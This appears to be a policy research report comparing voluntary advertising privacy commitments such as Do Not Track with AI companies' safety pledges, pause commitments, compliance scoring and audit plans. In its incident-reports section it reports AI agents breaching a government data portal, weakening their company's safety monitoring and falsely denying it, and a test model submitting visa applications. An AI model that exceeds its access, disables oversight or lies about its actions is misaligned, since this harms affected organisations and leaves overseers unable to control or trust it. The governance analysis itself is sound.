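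The changes to the text partly support the complaint. Early drafts required every signatory with a very powerful model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies should merely consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested, as did many advocacy groups. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify. The final code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

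Other demanding terms survived. Despite opposition from technology trade groups, signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. Some independent experts also wanted the code to concentrate on a few extreme dangers, so the pattern of changes does not show that company lobbying caused them. But advocates who cared most about discrimination clearly lost more than those who cared about catastrophe.

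### Six recommendations, tested on the EU code

Tene and Hughes ended with six recommendations for talks like these, and the EU process is a good test of them because it took place a decade later.

| Recommendation | Do Not Track group | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and achievable goals | No agreed meaning of "tracking" | Duties already set out in the AI Act |
| Clear rules for decisions | Disputed idea of consensus | No votes, chairs decide |
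| Fair representation | High fees, unpaid experts | Free entry, extra access for model providers |
| An early draft to argue over | First draft without rival options after 21 months | First draft after six weeks |
| A chair or editor who can settle the text | Contested authority | Accepted authority |
| A law in the background | None | The AI Act |

The EU process satisfied all but the third, and it produced a code that most of the large developers signed. One success isn't enough to tell which of the six mattered, but the American talks narrow it down. The Do Not Track group had an early definition to work from in 2011, and by the summer of 2013 it had a single draft and chairs who were willing to decide. The DAA still left. The law in the background seems to have mattered most, since it gave companies a reason to accept a chair's rulings even when they disliked them.

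A law alone is not enough either. The EU's 1995 data protection directive encouraged industries to write codes and submit them for approval, but in nearly twenty years only one organisation, a federation of direct marketers, submitted one at the European level. The directive set no deadline, and companies could comply with it well enough without a code. Companies had more reason to sign the AI Act's code, because the Act was new, its duties for model providers were vague, and signing was a simpler way to prove compliance.

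The EU method also removes the veto that consensus gives every side. This helped the advocates when companies wanted to drop outside evaluation, but hurt them when the chairs moved discrimination off the compulsory list. Under the W3C's rules, the advocates could probably have blocked that change, but then there might have been no code.

### Who wrote the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord?

The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the Seoul summit, agreed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the companies and announced them on 21 May 2024 without publishing any drafts for comment. No advocacy group is known to have taken part in the negotiations. Signatories promise to explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in judging their risks and their safety frameworks, so a company that involves none of them can keep the promise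 by saying so.

Advocates had even less to do with the September 2026 accord, if Zuckerberg is right that company leaders drafted the principles. No advocacy group signed it, and none is known to have seen a draft. In July 2000, privacy groups at least got one session with the text, run by government staff who had been reading the companies' drafts for months.

The six companies agreed to work out standards together, so most of the accord's detail is still to come. Advocates could comment on those standards if they see a draft early enough to change it. But they have no seat in the companies' meetings, and no statute like the AI Act obliges the companies to finish the standards.

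## How companies leave or weaken their commitments

A company can leave a voluntary commitment openly (an exit), as the DAA did when it quit the Do Not Track talks in September 2013. It can also stop keeping a promise without announcing it (a silent lapse) or, if it wrote the promise itself, publish a new version with weaker terms (a formal revision). Exits and lapses ended Do Not Track. The AI companies have mostly chosen revision, which at least lets outsiders compare the old and new texts.

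### Microsoft switches the signal on

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Until then the advertising industry had been willing to negotiate over the signal because, as Tene and Hughes explain, it knew that most people never change a default setting.

As an invented example, suppose an advertising network loses 60% of its revenue from each user whose signal it honours. If 5% of users turn the signal on, the network loses 3% of its total revenue, which it might accept to satisfy regulators, but if half of users send the signal, it loses 30%. Internet Explorer still had more than half of the desktop market in early 2014, so the larger loss was realistic once people moved to the new version.

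One participant told Tene and Hughes that the group had spent a year agreeing that the signal would be off by default, and that Microsoft had then acted alone to gain an advantage over Google and others. "There was no trust left," the participant said. The motive is plausible, since Google depended on advertising far more than Microsoft did, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft's default was a good idea.

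In AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With 'Do Not Track'*, Mayer defended having the Do Not Track signal on by default. Few people understand tracking, so he wanted the companies that profit from it to have to explain it. If the signal is on from the start, an ad company has to persuade users to turn it off. This is a good argument for a law, but it was weaker in a voluntary negotiation, because a company that disliked the default could ignore the signal.

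Internet Explorer 10 sent the Do Not Track signal by default, and some people soon arranged for websites to ignore it. Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist and an editor of the Do Not Track standard, had helped to found Apache, the free software that then ran more than half of the world's websites. In August 2012 he added two lines to Apache's standard configuration file that deleted the signal from Internet Explorer 10 requests before a website's own programs could read it. This also discarded the signal of users who had deliberately chosen it. Apache's developers switched the lines off in a release in early 2013. In October 2012 the DAA announced that it would not penalise members for ignoring the default signal.

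### Pressure from the browsers

In February 2013 Mozilla announced a plan to block third-party cookies in Firefox, using a feature Mayer had worked on. The browser would accept a cookie from the sporting goods shop, which Joe had chosen to visit, but refuse one from USAad, so USAad could no longer store the number 58213 on his computer. Mayer told AdExchanger that the feature "doesn't require everyone to agree on it."

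Tene and Hughes say both browser announcements set back the talks. Mayer told them instead that outside pressure produced what little movement there was. He said the advocates suddenly made concessions when Microsoft's default threatened to end the negotiation, and the advertising industry hinted at concessions when browser companies looked ready to block trackers by technical means.

The order of events partly supports him. The DAA presented its compromise in April 2013, two months after Mozilla's announcement. Mozilla postponed its plan in May, and the DAA submitted its much weaker text in July. But the growing number of people sending the signal also explains the July retreat. Mayer himself complained around the time of the May meeting that the advertisers had not reconsidered their hard line. If pressure from the browsers did produce the April offer, the offer lasted only about ten weeks.

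### The DAA leaves and the signal fades

The DAA withdrew from the W3C group on 17 September 2013, two months after the chairs had rejected its text. AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group* printed the letter from the DAA's managing director, Lou Mastria. He complained that after two years the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent. He also argued that the W3C was suited to complex technical issues, not public policy, and accused the chairs of disregarding procedure. As evidence he quoted Mayer, a leading opponent of the advertisers, who had resigned in July because he saw no path to consensus.

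The complaint about definitions was fair, but the group had lacked those definitions from the start, so the DAA's defeat that summer better explains the timing.

The DAA lost almost nothing by leaving, since websites and networks were free to ignore the signal, as MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* pointed out. Three of its member associations, including the NAI, stayed in the group and could keep objecting to drafts while the DAA had no stake in the result. Mastria promised that the DAA would immediately start its own work on browser signals, but no signal from that work came into general use. The DAA's February 2012 promise to respect choices made in the browser also lapsed, without any formal withdrawal.

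Yahoo, one of the first large companies to honour Do Not Track, stopped on 30 April 2014, saying that the wider industry had not adopted an effective standard. Its promise had put it at a disadvantage, because it gave up data that Google and Facebook, which had made no such promise, kept using. In April 2015 Microsoft announced that new versions of its browser would no longer send the signal by default. The DAA had left a year and a half earlier, and it did not return.

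The W3C group carried on, and in its last phase it tried to show that websites could use the signal to manage cookie consent under EU privacy law, which would have given them a legal reason to read it. Too few companies adopted the signal, and the group closed in January 2019. Soon afterwards Apple removed the setting from Safari because trackers could use it to help recognise a browser. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in February 2025 and pointed users to Global Privacy Control.

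### Anthropic's pause commitment

No large AI company seems to have openly withdrawn from the White House or Seoul commitments. Some promises have gone unmet for a time. In February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due, xAI published a draft that was mostly placeholders, and Gallagher notes that its fuller version came six months late. The more important changes are formal revisions, and the best documented is Anthropic's.

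Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required a matching set of safeguards at each capability threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's notes on the 2024 version still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

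Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference is clearest for a model that could do the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises research into better security, central logs of its AI development and public risk reports that outsiders review. These are substantial measures, but if they fall short of the recommended standard, Anthropic has promised to hold the model back only in certain competitive situations.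 The last row of this table shows the situation these promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
| Every rival with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
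| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The situation that Anthropic's promises don't cover is also the most likely one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead is unusual. And a single careless rival releases Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones.

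### The case for the change and the case against

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) partly blamed the difficulty of measurement. Under the 2023 policy, tests were supposed to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue confidently that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but the US government had not acted. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has described meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

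Gallagher reports that two people at Anthropic spoke more directly about competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it put the people judging the models under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the company might face a ruinous slowdown if they found that a model had crossed a threshold. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

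Karnofsky's point is the hardest to dismiss, because a harsh rule can distort the measurement that triggers it. But the company could have reduced that pressure by keeping the rule and having outsiders do the measuring. The argument that some safeguards are impossible to build is weaker. The old policy already required Anthropic not to train a model if it couldn't build the safeguards, but Anthropic was no longer willing to accept the disadvantage of stopping alone.

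The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected this reaction. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls that Anthropic staff encouraged this impression by describing the policy as an explicit commitment and urging the commenter to hold the company to it.

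Karnofsky is right about the text. Rivals had made weaker promises, so the condition in Anthropic's warning had arguably been met. But Anthropic gave up its promise before the promise had required it to pause. The danger it gave as its reason was that careless developers would overtake a careful one that had paused, and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### After version 3.0

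Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 3.4, dated 8 July, the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the listed situations. That goes a little further than a right to pause, but it isn't an obligation.

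Another revision in April strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version reduced access inside the company. Anthropic had promised to share the complete reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

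The July version also narrowed the threshold for automated research. Suppose that progress in AI would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, but the tools doubled it, keeping overall progress steady. Anthropic would then not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI was doubling the speed of research. Its reason is that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and in this example the steady trend might well continue.

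Anthropic has held models back without a rule that clearly required it. In April 2026 it restricted the release of its Mythos Preview model, and a comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company as saying that this decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the field had to slow down.

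Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Separately, the company had paused the general release of some new models until its filters against misuse improved, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

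These delays are good evidence that a company can act cautiously under a weak policy. But outsiders would have little basis for objecting if Anthropic changed its mind. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and the company itself will judge that progress. Anthropic may soon give itself clearer rules. In October it was planning a framework on the pace of AI development for 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

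Hermle and Leicht had also argued that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence against their argument, because the shares had been trading for only eleven days and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with the open-ended stop in the 2023 policy.

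### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has made its safeguards depend on its rivals. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

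OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability protects nobody once people can get it elsewhere. The objection is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, at the moment when it most wants to relax them.

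Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other protections, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It reasoned, much as Anthropic did a year later, that one company's protections do much less for society if a comparable model elsewhere lacks them.

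Meta published its framework that same month and promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already help with the same attack, the promise might not apply to Meta's. Meta could defend this test as a measure of the danger its own model adds, but it also meant that a careless competitor could make every later Meta model less likely to count as critical.

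In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for strict controls on AI and many of the reviewers share its concerns, so they were probably inclined to judge the companies harshly. But the published texts support their finding, at least for Anthropic.

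Clauses like these also affect one another. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one did, a company with a clause like OpenAI's could consider relaxing its requirements, even if the other four had behaved well. Careful companies have less power to raise standards, because Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety only if all of them are careful.

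### Why a promise made alone is the most exposed

A company loses more by pausing if its rivals carry on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that pauses loses 10 when rivals can take its customers, but only 2 when everyone pauses. Suppose also that the pause is worth 4 to the company, through a better reputation and a lower risk of disaster. Overall, the company loses 6 if it pauses alone, while each company gains 2 if they all pause. A company therefore has a reason to break a promise it made alone even if, with the same values, it would have a reason to keep a joint one.

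A promise made by one company is also easier to change than a joint code. When a company leaves a joint code, the other members have a reason to protest, because they still bear the costs of complying and must now compete with a company that doesn't. Anthropic needed only its board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy.

According to Nolan, Amodei proposed in November 2026 that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days.

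Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but notes that candidates may praise a practice just to show Anthropic that they would fit in. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to build more powerful AI by staying ahead.

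The record fits both of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so publishing a framework did become common practice. But all three companies weakened the promise to stop, which was the most demanding part.

In tracking, by contrast, Microsoft upset the talks by being stricter. Its default threatened the advertisers' revenue much more than its own, so they had a reason to abandon the negotiation. A strict AI company mostly hurts its own business. When Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI and Google may gain customers, so they have no reason to object, and Anthropic comes under pressure to loosen its terms. An AI company could threaten its rivals' revenue this way only if it controlled something they needed. For example, a large cloud provider could refuse to run models that had not passed outside tests.

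## How outsiders check whether companies comply

Outsiders could see how Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment because the company publishes each version of its policy. It is harder to find out whether a company follows its current policy. Advertising networks were easier to check because a network that tracks people with cookies has to store them on those people's own computers, where anyone can look.

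Suppose a researcher wants to test USAad's opt-out. She starts with a clean browser, opens the sporting goods shop's page and finds a USAad cookie containing the number 58213. She then opts out on the NAI's website and reloads the shop's page. If a general opt-out cookie has replaced the number, USAad can no longer recognise her by her cookie. If 58213 is still there, USAad can keep adding to her file. The number may also disappear and then return on her next visit. She doesn't need USAad's permission to run the test, and anyone who doubts her result can repeat it the same day.

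### The NAI's opt-out page in 2007

Dixon's 2007 report included tests of whether the opt-out cookies reached people's computers. According to the report's web edition, the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative*, the testers used different computers, browsers and internet connections, and set the browsers to accept all cookies. They ticked the boxes on the NAI's opt-out page, which told visitors whether each opt-out had worked.

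More than half of the opt-outs failed on some common set-ups. Firefox and Internet Explorer on Windows and Safari on a Mac accepted only some of the cookies, while Firefox on a Mac passed one test. In a volunteer's screenshot, only two opt-outs had worked. The forum gave no overall failure rate because firewalls and other settings changed the results so much.

These tests show that the tool was unreliable, but they don't show who was at fault. The NAI blamed factors outside its control, such as corporate network security, and told the FTC that its staff solved the vast majority of reported problems. It also estimated that its opt-out page had received about a million visits in 2006, but nobody outside the industry knew how many of those visits had led to a successful opt-out.

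### Mayer's test of 64 networks

In July 2011, two months before the Do Not Track group first met, Jonathan Mayer and his colleagues at Stanford University published a test of what the networks did after a user successfully opted out. They wrote software that recorded how cookies changed when a user opted out. *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, reports that the researchers surveyed the websites of 75 NAI members and found tracking content on 64.

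Thirty-three of the 64 ad networks left tracking cookies in place after users opted out, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Study*, a reprinted news article. Asia IP's *Some Web Advertisers Continue to Track Users Who Opt Out* (2012) quotes Mayer as saying 32, and MediaPost's *Ad Networks Continue Tracking Users Who Opt Out* reports the 33 as a share of all 75 members. Some networks deleted their cookies but restored them when the researchers returned, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

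How bad the result looks depends on which promise one tests. About half of the networks could still track people who had opted out, which is what those people would care about, but the NAI's code required networks only to stop targeting ads at them. At least eight networks, about one in eight, broke promises in their own privacy policies. At least ten others did more than they had promised and removed their tracking cookies. The DAA's rules had the same gap. *Tracking the Trackers* (Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, 2011) points out that DAA members had to offer an opt-out from advertising based on tracking, but not from the tracking itself.

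Charles Curran, who ran the NAI, replied that the study blurred this distinction and that networks sometimes needed data for other purposes, such as measuring clicks. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested to MediaPost that some companies might be discarding the data as soon as it arrived, though he thought the findings raised legitimate questions. A browser test can't settle that, because it shows what data a network can collect, not what the network does with it. Mayer also warned that the findings were preliminary and came from experimental software.

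### Notices on a hundred websites

The DAA's rules also required a notice on every page that collected or used data for behavioural advertising. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested compliance with this rule in *AdChoices?* (2011). In March 2011 they opened the home pages of the 100 most popular websites in the US and the first three links on each. They used a browser add-on to identify the advertising networks present. They ignored advertisements that matched the subject of the page, such as drug advertisements on a medical site, because the rule probably didn't cover those.

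That left 164 pages with other advertisements and at least one NAI member present, and only 35% of them had the notice. When the researchers repeated the test that summer, 50% of 155 pages had it.

The researchers couldn't tell by looking which advertisements were behavioural, so they relied on industry estimates that about 80% were. If only about 80% of pages needed a notice, compliance rose from roughly 44% to 63%. Some of the gain came from a less visible notice, a single link at the bottom of the page, which three sites used in the spring and at least 15 used in the summer.

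The team also tested the opt-out pages of the NAI and the DAA in three browsers. In February the DAA's page failed for AOL, one of the biggest networks, in two of the browsers and for AudienceScience in the third. In August the NAI's page failed for ten members in Internet Explorer. Even an opt-out that worked covered only the companies that were members when the person opted out, so someone who had opted out of every NAI member in February would have missed a dozen by August.

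In another Carnegie Mellon study, *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out*, researchers watched 45 people try to use nine privacy tools in a laboratory. They published it as a technical report in October 2011 and presented it at a conference in 2012. They tested browser settings and tools that set opt-out cookies, including the DAA's own, among others (Carnegie Mellon University, 2011). Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Opting Out* that the settings people chose often failed to protect them as much as they expected, "or to do anything at all." With about five people per tool, the study is too small to rank the tools, but its participants had trouble with the kind of choice the advertising code depended on.

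### What changed after the tests

The tests quickly had political effects. Consumer Watchdog asked the FTC to investigate the networks that had promised to stop tracking and hadn't. At a House hearing the same week, Representative Henry Waxman cited the Stanford results as proof that self-regulation wasn't working. Several Republicans on the committee doubted the need for a law.

The Carnegie Mellon data show how the networks responded, because Komanduri and colleagues recorded how each network defined its opt-out in early 2011 and again that summer. Six strengthened their definitions, for example from a promise not to target advertisements to a promise to collect no data, and four weakened theirs. One of the four was 24/7 Real Media, which MediaPost had named among the networks that kept tracking cookies despite their privacy policies. In the spring the researchers classed its policy as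 a promise to collect no data from people who opted out, but by the end of the summer it promised only not to target advertisements at them.

A company that fails a test can change either its conduct or its promise, and changing the promise is easier. 24/7 Real Media may have had another reason to change its promise, since that summer it also added a statement that it followed the DAA's principles, and it may have been rewriting the whole policy for that purpose. But it would have done better in a second test even if it had changed only the policy's text.

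Komanduri and colleagues attributed most of the improvements to a deadline. The Interactive Advertising Bureau had told its members to comply with the DAA's rules by 29 August 2011 and could suspend those that didn't. Twenty-two NAI members changed their privacy policies that August, ten of them in the last week before the deadline. A published test alone would not explain that rush. Even so, only 18 of the 74 NAI members stated, as the rules required, that they followed the DAA's principles.

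Outside testing of trackers has since become easier. *Do Opt-Outs Really Opt Me Out?* (2022) describes software that automatically compares a tracker's opt-out policy with the data the browser sends. In March 2026 the privacy company webXray tested more than 7,000 popular websites from a Californian address and found that 55% set advertising cookies despite an opt-out signal, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*.

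### What a browser cannot show

These tests could not check some of the advertising rules. Komanduri and colleagues could not check three of the DAA's seven principles, the ones on data security, sensitive data, and getting consent before changing practices, because all three concerned what companies did on their own machines. In its review of its members for 2010, the NAI found one company using health information to target advertisements without the consent the code required. The Stanford team's method could not have caught this, because the health information was in the company's files and not in the cookie.

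Most AI safety commitments are hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders can read what a company publishes and question its released models, as people did when they measured how often xAI's models lied. But a company tests unreleased models, guards their weights and monitors its agents on its own premises, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of this work.

### Scoring 16 companies on public evidence

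Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 had complied. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each company and looked for evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed that it had done what the question described, and 0 if they didn't. Leaks and press reports didn't count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

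The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Three questions covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven companies scored zero. The average works out to eight of 48 possible points, so the other five companies together earned eight of their possible 15.

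A company that disclosed nothing about how it protected its model weights scored zero, so a zero doesn't mean that the weights were unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential attackers. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

The score therefore combines what a company does with what it discloses. For example, a company that does 80% of what it promised and publishes evidence of 60% of that would score 48%. A company that does only half of what it promised but documents all of it would score 50%, and so rank higher despite doing less. The method can also overrate a company, since the researchers had no way to verify most of what the documents described.

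Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing, reasonably, that companies that make public promises and praise transparency should show how they keep them. The scores are good evidence of how little the public could verify 17 months after the first promises, but weak evidence of how many promises the companies broke. Mayer could say that eight networks had broken their promises because he could observe their cookies. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

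### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more ground and relies more on judgement. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. They arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in each area. The overall grades use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

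| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Points | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | no |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | no |

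The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also helps a company's grade. Companies earn credit on one indicator for engaging with the survey, and their answers give reviewers evidence on subjects they seldom write about, such as whistleblower protection. Z.ai finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, so the survey could easily have decided their order.

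The institute's campaigning also shows in the indicators. One gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no full safety framework.

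The changes between editions are more informative than the grades, because the institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, and a panel that is too strict in both editions will still notice a company getting worse. Several indicators are public safety benchmarks that anyone can run on a released model, and this part of the index resembles the cookie tests. Another panel could regrade the rest from the evidence the institute publishes, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights.

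### Incident reports

People outside an AI company may notice damage that its system causes. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers leaves traces there, much as USAad left a cookie on Joe's computer. But the public learned about most of the 2026 incidents from the companies themselves.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

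OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing so many cases, but the number of published cases is a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and catches 19, while another has 60 and catches six. If both publish everything they catch, the second looks about three times safer. If outsiders then punish the first for its longer list, both companies have a reason to monitor their agents less carefully.

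A company's own monitoring may also fail. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). If an agent tampered with a company's records, an outside auditor relying on them could be misled just as the company could.

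The US government began asking for reports that month. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the first action of the White House task force to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Signatories of the EU's code had already promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

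### The accord's auditors

The September 2026 accord may let outsiders see company work that the public can't. According to the text quoted by the Free Press Journal, external auditors will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and report to a committee of independent directors. The companies call these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*).

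The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the task force. Stan set out the timetable on 6 December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for building its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
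| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee to check compliance |

The accord is easier to check because it sets dates. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company whether it has an auditor. In 2011, a deadline produced more change in a few weeks than the advertising industry had made in the previous two years. But the Interactive Advertising Bureau could suspend its members, whereas the accord's dates are voluntary. The last date is also less firm, because the companies only "will aim to have" their committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

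A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee is due to review compliance by the day those standards are due, and because the audit has no completion deadline, the directors may have only the company's own account to review.

The scope of an audit is also uncertain. An auditor who assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" takes the company's intentions as given. A company that intends to check one in a thousand of its agents' actions, and does so, would pass even if that is far too few. In December the White House described a broader job, hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". That auditor would have to assess the models as well as the controls, and would probably need continuous access to unreleased models and to the logs of what agents do inside the company. Auditors who see only documents would be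 in much the same position as Wang and colleagues, though they would have more documents.

Each company will hire its own auditor and presumably pay for it, just as websites paid TRUSTe to certify them. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 10 a year from a client for five years, and reporting a serious fault carries a 40% chance of losing that client. The expected cost of reporting is then 20. If the auditor stays silent and the fault later becomes public, the damage to its reputation costs it 100. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost of silence is 10, so the auditor has a reason to keep quiet. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is 30, and reporting is the better choice.

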